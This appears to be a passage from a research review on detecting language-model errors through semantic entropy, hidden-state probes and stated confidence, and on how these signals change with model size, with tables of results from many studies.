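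The probes' lead can stay constant whether or not the probes themselves improve. For example, scores of 0.70 against 0.62 and of 0.85 against 0.77 both give a lead of 8 points. Kossen and colleagues show the absolute scores only in charts, without exact values for either model size. Comparing those scores across sizes would also put the 70B probe at a disadvantage, because the researchers joined the hidden states of five layers, which gives 20,480 inputs for the 7B model and 40,960 for the 70B model, but used the same 2,000 training questions for both. The best figures for absolute scores by model size are still the 0.78 to 0.81 that Farquhar and colleagues found, and those are for sampled entropy, not for the probes.

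Sampling ten answers detected errors better than either kind of probe on new tasks, so the cheaper method does lose something.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. The model's hidden states may directly represent its uncertainty about meaning, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy grading. Alternatively, a correctness probe may learn shortcuts that work for only one set of questions, such as recognising a subject on which the model does badly. Their finding that entropy is easier to predict than correctness fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

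Later work has built on these probes more often than it has retested them. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) applies them to models that answer from retrieved documents, and compares the probes' readings before and after the layers thought to store facts. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over an earlier detector. But the new detector differs from the old one in several ways, so the gains don't measure how well the probes themselves work.

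### The same wrong answer every time

Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said of consistent mistakes that "this new method won't catch that". A semantic-entropy probe has the same problem because its training labels put consistent right and wrong answers in the same "low" group, so even a perfect probe would label a consistent mistake as low entropy.

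On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to be very useful. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes trained on correctness scored between 0.77 and 0.92. However, TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for semantic entropy, and the probes may have learned regularities of the test, as may those in Park and colleagues' study.

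Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are in models of different sizes. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested Qwen 2.5 from 3B to 72B and Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while consistent ones stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors were consistent.

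Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which turns a two-to-one preference between two tokens into four-to-one. This may inflate their counts of consistent errors, some of which would probably vary at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

The table compares four detectors on trivia, for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The scores are AUROCs, and each column shows how well the detectors separate right answers from only one type of error. The probe is a small neural network trained on graded trivia answers.

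| Detector | 7B, consistent errors | 7B, inconsistent errors | 14B, consistent errors | 14B, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.445 | 0.912 | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| P(True) | 0.748 | 0.837 | 0.705 | 0.852 |
| Probe | 0.863 | 0.947 | 0.851 | 0.957 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.909 | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.978 |

Semantic entropy's failure in the first and third columns follows almost by definition. If every error has zero entropy, a right answer can at best tie with an error, and a right answer that varied at all ranks as less certain than every error. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so 0.445 would correspond to a share of 89%. The other rows are more informative because P(True) and the probe don't rely on repeated sampling, yet both are still worse at detecting consistent errors. Orgad and colleagues' probes had similar trouble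 identifying questions to which a model would keep giving the same wrong answer.

If consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models, semantic entropy should detect errors less well in those models, even when its performance on each type of error stays the same. Suppose a small model makes 60 errors and a large one makes 20, and 10 of each model's errors are consistent. With an AUROC of 0.45 on consistent errors and 0.91 on the rest, the overall AUROC would be 0.83 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one.

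Farquhar and colleagues saw no such drop between 7B and 70B, but they used older models and sampled at a higher temperature. The shift in real models may also be milder than in this example. The direction of the trend in Tan and colleagues' study seems fairly secure because it appears in two model families, but its overall effect on detection is still uncertain.

### Unsupported claims in long answers

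*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a related trend in long answers. Chakrabarti checked the claims of Qwen3 models against the web and computed the semantic entropy of the unsupported ones. Between the 0.6B and 8B models, entropy fell from 0.365 to 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run, and from 0.264 to 0.167 for unsupported claims that directly followed another. By this measure, the larger model's mistakes look more like settled beliefs, and so do mistakes that follow an earlier one.

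Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy stops detecting the follow-on claims, but these numbers can't show that because they cover only unsupported claims. If entropy on supported claims fell just as much, supported and unsupported claims would be as easy to tell apart as before. Follow-on claims, the harder cases, also made up a smaller share of the unsupported claims in the comparison as models grew, falling from 86% at 0.6B to 69% at 8B.

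### Adding a second signal

Only some newer models seem more prone to confident errors. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy on trivia with a probe that predicts correctness from the question.

| Model | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Correctness probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
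| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy varied by 0.132 among four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with no pattern by size. In Qwen3, many answers had an entropy of almost exactly zero, including quite a few wrong ones. The probe scored those answers differently from one another, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

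An AUROC can hide how serious zero-entropy errors are for a system that must keep its error rate low. If 40% of answers have zero entropy and a fifth of those are wrong, even the strictest entropy threshold leaves an error rate of 20% among the answers it accepts. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit in Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where no entropy-based score could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused to answer nearly every question.

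Their remedy is a second logistic regression that combines the entropy score with the probe's score. On average over the four models, it detected errors better than entropy alone on all three sets of questions, and it usually kept error rates closer to their targets. But on the hardest medical questions, adding the probe to sampled semantic entropy didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. The combination works partly because the two signals overlap only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.54. Unlike semantic entropy alone, it requires graded answers.

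Tan and colleagues instead passed the first model's answer through a second language model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. They then averaged this probe's score with that of the first model's probe, using a weight chosen on held-out data. Different models seldom repeat each other's consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a consistent error.

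Adding the second model improved the detection of consistent errors in every case tested, even when it was smaller than the first. The largest gains came from bigger models. For consistent science errors by Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 with its own hidden states to 0.879 when Llama 3.1 70B was added. When Qwen 2.5 72B was the second model, the best weight on the 7B model's own hidden states was zero, so the detector relied entirely on the larger model to judge the answers and no longer measured what the 7B model knows about itself.

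## Control experiments on what the probes read

A high AUROC shows that a model's hidden states contain information that predicts its success, but doesn't identify that information. The probe could be detecting whether the model can recall the fact, but it could also be detecting that the question is hard for any model, that it belongs to a subject or format in which this model does badly, or that it concerns someone obscure. An outside observer could learn the last three from the questions and a record of graded answers.

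| What the probe may be reading | What follows if it reads nothing else | Control |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the question is for any model | Another model's hidden states predict success equally well | Train a probe on one model's hidden states and another model's results |
| The question's subject or format | A classifier that sees only the text does equally well, and neither works on new subjects | Train a text-only classifier, and keep the subjects of training and test questions apart |
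| How well known the person or thing is | Popularity predicts success equally well, and the probe misses errors about famous subjects | Compare the probe with page views, and test errors about famous subjects separately |

These explanations overlap, since questions about obscure people are hard for most models, so no single control separates them completely.

### Two models of the same size

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and roughly equal ability but different training data. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own trivia results, then looked at test questions that only one of the two had answered correctly.

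| Questions | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model has the higher average P(IK) on the questions it got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the gap between the two models' averages would be the same in both rows. But training on the labels could produce this pattern without any self-knowledge. If A is good at history, its P(IK) head can learn to give history questions high scores just by recognising the subject.

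So the researchers also trained each model on the other's results.

| Starting model | AUROC, predicting A's success | AUROC, predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Within each column the labels are the same, so only the starting model differs. B has an advantage in predicting its own success, and A has essentially none. To average the two fairly, suppose each AUROC is the sum of how well the starting model predicts anyone's success, how predictable the target model is, and a bonus when the two are the same model. The first two parts cancel in

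(0.8633 + 0.8717 − 0.8631 − 0.8460)/2 ≈ 0.013

The model-specific part was therefore real but small. However, this result comes from a single pair of models, and fine-tuning the whole network may have helped each model learn about the other.

### A classifier that sees only the text

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave a logistic regression only an embedding of each question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. They trained it, like their probe, on each model's TriviaQA results. The table gives AUROCs on trivia and average AUROCs over three other factual sets (birth years, cities and medals).

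| Model | Trivia, text | Trivia, probe | Other facts, text | Other facts, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.674 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.639 | 0.711 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.644 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.608 | 0.786 |

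On trivia, the text classifier outperforms the probe by about 0.05 AUROC for every model except the largest, so a trivia AUROC of 0.80 is not evidence of self-knowledge on its own. The hidden states may still contain at least as much information as the text, because the probe is the cruder method.

On new subjects, the probe does better in 23 of 24 comparisons, counting arithmetic but not GSM8K, and loses only for Qwen on medals. Its average lead on the three factual sets is 0.06 to 0.09 in the four small models, 0.12 at 32B and 0.18 at 70B. This growing lead is the clearest sign in the study that internal signals improve with size, clearer than the probe's own scores. However, the models also differ in training, and a large model's hidden states may simply represent difficulty or fame in a form that carries over better to new subjects.

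*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. sBERT is too small to know many facts, but it reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. A text classifier can exploit several cues. Some questions offer two options, so a guess is right half the time, and some subjects are much easier for Llama than others. Incomplete answer lists also make some failures predictable. If the list gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader marks his other fields wrong, and a classifier can learn to predict failure on that type of question.

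The researchers then removed the two-option questions from some datasets and split others so that training and test questions came from different subjects. The table gives the AUROC of a small neural-network probe, followed by its lead over the text classifier.

| Dataset | 8B, probe | 8B, lead | 70B, probe | 70B, lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.899 | 0.029 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.128 | 0.687 | 0.154 |
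| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.122 | 0.744 | 0.106 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.732 | 0.178 | 0.694 | 0.149 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions | 0.757 | 0.116 | 0.755 | 0.102 |
| Mintaka, the same with new subjects | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.710 | 0.123 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.837 | 0.160 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.666 | 0.089 |

The ParaRel probe scores very high when the subjects stay the same, but its AUROC drops by about 0.2 at both model sizes when they change. Its lead over the text classifier still grows, because the text classifier's AUROC drops by more.

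The lead is larger at 70B in four rows and smaller in the other four, so it doesn't grow consistently with size. In all three rows with new subjects, though, the 70B model has a lower AUROC and a larger lead, which shows that the two can move in opposite directions as models grow. The differences are only 0.011 to 0.026 and could be noise.

Seo and colleagues treat the 8-billion-parameter model's lead over sBERT as a measure of self-awareness. This probably overestimates self-awareness, because part of the lead comes from the model representing the meaning of questions better than sBERT does.

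### Using one model to predict another

Another language model of similar size is a fairer outsider. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all frozen. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states for the same question.

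On full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states had no advantage in predicting each model's success. Gemma's had one on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success. Gemma's lead therefore seems to come from a better representation of the question rather than from self-knowledge.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects Gemma's success will usually predict Llama's too. Those questions can't reveal self-knowledge in this test, so the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own hidden states than with the best outsider's, averaged over layers, after the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model.

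| Model whose success the probes predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

The leads are about as small as the one in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, and the 32B model's is no larger than the others'. There was no consistent lead on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. The results by layer fit this account, since the lead on factual questions is near zero in the early layers and grows from roughly a third of the way through the network, where other research has located the recall of facts.

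Testing only on disagreements makes the lead hard to interpret. Whenever the outside model is right on these questions, the target model is wrong, so any signal of the outside model's own correctness counts against it when predicting the target's. The lead is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain by probing the target model rather than another. The absolute scores are also poor. Even the best layer of a model's own hidden states gives an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

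In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison near 70 billion parameters, but fine-tuned the models instead of probing frozen ones. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an MMLU question whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, also trained to predict Llama's correctness, was right 78.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would score about as well as either model. The figures can't show that self-knowledge is absent, because they don't show that either model learned to pick out Llama's errors.

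Xiao and colleagues' better evidence is that training a predictor on other models' graded answers helps. They trained one Qwen3 8B predictor on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The predictors read the answer as well as the question, so some of their skill is ordinary fact-checking.

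The choice of comparison model also matters. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which tested 21 open models with prompts, points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two had different training data. It therefore compares each model with one that has nearly identical knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues' pair of models is closer to such a match than three models from three developers.

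### Famous names

Popularity explains some of what probes read, but not most of it. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes to predict, from a name alone, what share of questions about that person or thing a model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 names with about five questions each. In six models, the probes' predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

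Page views only approximate how familiar a model is with a name, though they may do so better for larger models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probabilities that 22 models assign to the names. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and was higher in larger models. Accuracy also doesn't rise with popularity in every model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the share of DeepSeek V3.2's facts that were correct rose from 0.374 for the least documented subjects to 0.480 for the most documented, while Llama 4 Scout's fell from 0.464 to 0.434.

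Errors about famous subjects are a harder test. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near Chicago's, so the wrong answer comes from a real association. To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

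In Llama 3 8B, associated errors made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. Detectors separated correct answers from other errors with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Part of the difference between the two kinds of error comes from the selection method, since they selected associated errors for relying on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do. But in a separate test, when they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

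### Comparing probes across model sizes

Even a probe that passes these controls can give a misleading size trend, because larger models differ in several ways that affect its score.

Larger models usually have longer hidden states. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) examined Qwen3 embedding models, in which the length rises from 1,024 entries at 0.6B to 4,096 at 8B. A longer vector can hold more information but gives the probe more weights to fit. Compressing every hidden state to the same length removes the difference. One of Gottesman and Geva's probes comes close to this, since it reads 50 numbers whatever the model's size. Between Llama 2 7B and 13B, its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.48, and the full-length probe's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The two Pythia models show a similar decline with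 both probes, so vector length doesn't seem to cause the decline.

Which questions a model gets wrong also changes as its accuracy rises. For example, a set of 100 questions might have 40 about famous people, 20 about moderately known people and 40 about obscure ones, with each question scored only by the person's fame. These scores contain no information about the model being tested. If a small model gets all the famous questions right, half of the middle group and none of the obscure ones, the AUROC is 0.98. If a large model gets all of the first two groups right and half of the obscure ones, the same scores give an AUROC of only 0.875.

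Using a fixed set of questions is therefore necessary but not enough. Researchers could also test the probes only on questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two probes would then have the same right and wrong cases to separate, though this leaves out the questions where the models' knowledge differs. Researchers could instead match accuracy, for example by comparing a small model with an early training checkpoint of a larger one that gets as many questions right.

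A related problem affects P(True) and probes that read the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that small models' answers are easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. A larger model judging its own answers therefore has a harder task, so AUROC could stay flat across model sizes even if larger models are better judges. Having every size judge the same answers makes the task equally difficult, but it measures knowledge of the subject more than self-knowledge. Having each size judge the answers of every size shows both effects.

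Finally, almost any property may be easier to read from the hidden states of larger models. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, a property unrelated to whether a model knows an answer. The probes generally improved with model size on essays from familiar collections. On collections left out of training, the average agreement score fell from 0.587 to 0.379, and no model size was reliably best. If a correctness probe improves with size only on familiar questions, the improvement may likewise come from hidden states that are easier to read in general.

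A common control compares each probe with one trained on shuffled labels. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) used this control on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly more accurate than the shuffled version, by at least five percentage points. That guards against chance results, but it can't correct for hidden states that become easier to read in general as models grow, because the shuffled probe should stay near chance at every size. Li and Kim's tests on other sentence properties, such as plausibility and truth, are closer to the control needed to compare model sizes. If a correctness probe improves no faster with model size than probes for unrelated properties, its improvement isn't specific to self-knowledge.

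The swapped-training calculation from the two 12B models is a more direct solution. It cancels out differences in how readable each model's hidden states are and how predictable its errors are. Running it on an 8B pair and a 70B pair from the same two families would show whether the advantage of probing a model's own hidden states grows with size. Ashuach and colleagues' three smaller models could supply most of the 8B comparison. Xiao and colleagues' pair could supply the 70B comparison, but only with probes on frozen hidden states and AUROC in place of accuracy.

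## How stated confidence changes with model size

Stated confidence is the only measure that researchers can compare across all models, including those whose developers release neither weights nor token probabilities. If larger models state their confidence more accurately, the gap between their internal signals and their stated confidence can shrink even as probes improve.

### Ways of asking

In the simplest format, the model gives an answer and a percentage in the same reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared this with other formats on five chat models. In some, the model gave up to four guesses, each with its own probability, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. In others, the model answered first and rated its answer in response to a second message. Other formats replaced numbers with a scale of phrases from "Almost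 certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted each phrase to a number using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy on other questions where it had chosen that phrase.

Models expressed confidence about as well in phrases as in numbers, but asking for more guesses made a bigger difference. On science exam questions, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. The extra guesses mostly brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, and did less to improve how well it ranked answers by likelihood of being correct. The area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which depends partly on ranking, rose only from 0.744 to 0.763.

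A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Abstention amounts to a two-level confidence scale. It separates the questions the model answers from those it declines, but doesn't rank the questions within either group by confidence.

A small change in wording can leave almost no stated confidence to measure. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, put each question to small open models in five wordings and asked for confidence in a follow-up message. With one wording, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment task, although it usually gave one with the others. A study that drops the unreadable replies measures confidence only on the remaining answers.

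Adding worked examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help either. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, three examples slightly improved the Brier score of stated confidence on GSM8K but worsened it on trivia for all three models tested. Qwen3 8B's trivia score rose from 0.246 to 0.272.

### Nearly the same number every time

Instruction-tuned models often state nearly the same high confidence for every answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

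This habit puts a limit on the AUROC. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions, writes one fixed high number after most answers, and writes something lower after a share c of them. The best possible case is that every lower number falls on a wrong answer. A fraction c/(1 − a) of the wrong answers then ranks below all the right ones, and the rest tie with them, so

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + c/(2(1 − a))

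as long as c is no larger than 1 − a. With 60% accuracy and 10% lower numbers, the limit is 0.625. If the lower numbers fall on right and wrong answers at the same rate, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The limit loosens as accuracy rises. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives lower numbers to 10% of its answers, those could in principle be exactly the wrong answers, for an AUROC of 1. A larger model could therefore keep giving lower numbers this rarely and still rank its answers well, provided it gave them to the answers it got wrong.

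### Early hints about size

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They also tried smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but these got so many answers wrong that always stating 0% confidence would have looked reasonably calibrated. The study therefore doesn't show how stated confidence changes with model size.

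Tian and colleagues' results can only be used to compare releases, because the developers of four of the five models hadn't disclosed their sizes. When asked for one guess and a percentage confidence in it, GPT-4 had a lower ECE than GPT-3.5 on trivia (0.024 against 0.068), science questions (0.201 against 0.234) and TruthfulQA (0.350 against 0.389). The researchers also found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. But they estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers, since many providers didn't expose token probabilities, and the advantage was much less consistent in the open model Llama 2 70B.

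A third early paper, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), tested several ways of prompting models for their confidence. According to the summary in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it found that stated confidence was often too high, but usually better calibrated in more capable models. That improvement could come from higher accuracy alone, just as a model that always writes 90% becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises towards 90%.

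### Eleven models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA file listed the correct option first in all 817 questions, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Otherwise, a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%.

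The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets, and it hardly varied with size. Accuracy rose steadily with size within each family. In Qwen, it went from 33.7% to 91.8% on ARC and from 22.4% to 78.5% on TruthfulQA. The table gives each Qwen model's ECE and AUROC, and the ECE it would have had if it had written 90% after every answer.

| Model | ARC, ECE | ARC, ECE if always 90% | ARC, AUROC | TruthfulQA, ECE | TruthfulQA, ECE if always 90% | TruthfulQA, AUROC |
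|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 | 0.631 | 0.676 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 | 0.412 | 0.471 | 0.495 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.537 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.629 |

The larger models look far better calibrated, but almost none of the improvement comes from greater caution about doubtful answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) would fall nearly as much with model size if every answer were given 90% confidence. Shen reaches the same conclusion from the medians.

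The AUROC improves with size in Qwen, from about chance at 0.5B to 0.655 and 0.629 at 14B. The other two families don't show the same rise. Between the 1B and 8B Llama models, the AUROC went from 0.531 to 0.538 on ARC and from 0.503 to 0.519 on TruthfulQA. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.640 on TruthfulQA but only 0.509 on ARC, where it answered 89.2% of the questions correctly. The models used about 20 different confidence values on average, so ties probably don't fully explain the low scores, although some of those values may have been rare.

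In the smallest models, even the scale of stated confidence is hard to correct. Kadavath and colleagues had corrected overconfident token probabilities with a single temperature, but a temperature can't move a probability from above 50% to below it. Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. If its stated confidence is always above 50%, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and the best one Shen found gave 0.283. Platt scaling, which also shifts the log-odds by a constant, reduced the ECE to 0.060.

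Shen then tested whether stated confidence could be used to decide which questions a model should pass to a person. Using 200 graded questions per task, the method looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would be at most 20%, with 95% certainty. It found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task. Qwen 2.5 14B kept 99.8% of the ARC questions, as expected given that it gets only 8.2% of them wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.3% of them, and its error rate fell only from 12.1% to 10.8%. Filtering by stated confidence reduced the error rate substantially only for the 14B model on TruthfulQA, where it kept 43.6% of the questions and its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%.

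### Confidence on questions the models usually get wrong

If stated confidence barely changes with difficulty, it should exceed accuracy by the most on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit is consistent with this. Five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence. On four easier question sets, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse.

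Grading errors may have widened the gap. The audit scored multiple-choice answers by the first character of the reply. When one prompt wording asked for reasoning first, replies began with words such as "Let" or "The", and measured accuracy on ARC fell from about 80% to 14%. Better scoring of the same replies restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The audit also used the first-character method on MMLU-Pro, so some answers it counted as confident errors could have been correct.

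The expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models' stated confidence shows no trend with size. In order of parameter count, it was 0.625, 0.608, 0.783, 0.707 and 0.673. The models come from five developers, and the largest has fewer than 8 billion parameters, so any trend would be hard to see.

Prompt wording can also change how much a larger model seems to improve. In Phalod's tests of P(True) on TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose by 0.119 between the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 with one wording, but by only 0.045 with another. If a size comparison uses a single prompt for stated confidence, the gain it measures could also depend on the wording.

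### Models that reason before they answer

Stated confidence looks much better in reasoning models. Pandey and colleagues asked seven of them to give their confidence as a percentage after reasoning and answering. Four of the seven are open models of known size. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence on Big-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks), GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The last column gives the average AUROC of semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, over the same three sets.

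| Model | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average | Semantic entropy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.785 | 0.655 | 0.747 | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.778 | 0.727 | 0.826 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.838 | 0.765 |

The average rises at every step, and the larger model does better on all three sets in both the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. This is the best evidence that stated confidence can improve with size, because AUROC doesn't rise merely because a model is right more often. The score for semantic entropy rises much less, and stated confidence overtakes it only in the largest model.

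The evidence is limited because each family has only two sizes and each set has at most 300 questions. Qwen3 4B's score on MMLU-Pro covers only 225 of that set's questions. Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS-20B differ in developer and architecture as well as size. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so its parameter count isn't directly comparable with that of an ordinary model.

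Three closed models show how much training can matter. Over the same three sets, stated confidence averaged 0.840 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.798 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.590 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its answers less well than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

It is less clear whether the reasoning itself improves the statements. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yoon and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, as finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence. The 14B models in the two studies fit that claim, since Qwen 2.5 scored 0.629 and 0.655 in Shen's tests and Qwen3 averages 0.729 here, but the difference could also come from the questions, which weren't the same, or from Qwen3 being a newer generation. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking chat models to reason first didn't improve the calibration of their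 statements. Perhaps the benefit requires training a model to reason.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on 17 tasks. They report averages over the three models, so the results can't show a trend with size, but they do show a large difference between subjects. With one answer per question, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.792 on business questions and 0.574 on law. That difference is larger than the one between Qwen3 4B and GPT-OSS-120B in Pandey and colleagues' averages, so two studies of size could easily disagree just because they chose different subjects.

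Del and colleagues also asked each model each question several times and averaged the confidence attached to the most common answer. In mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.713 with one sample to 0.814 with eight. Outside mathematics, the gains were less than half as large. Part of the improvement may come from the answers, because a vote over eight samples can change which answer the confidence score applies to.

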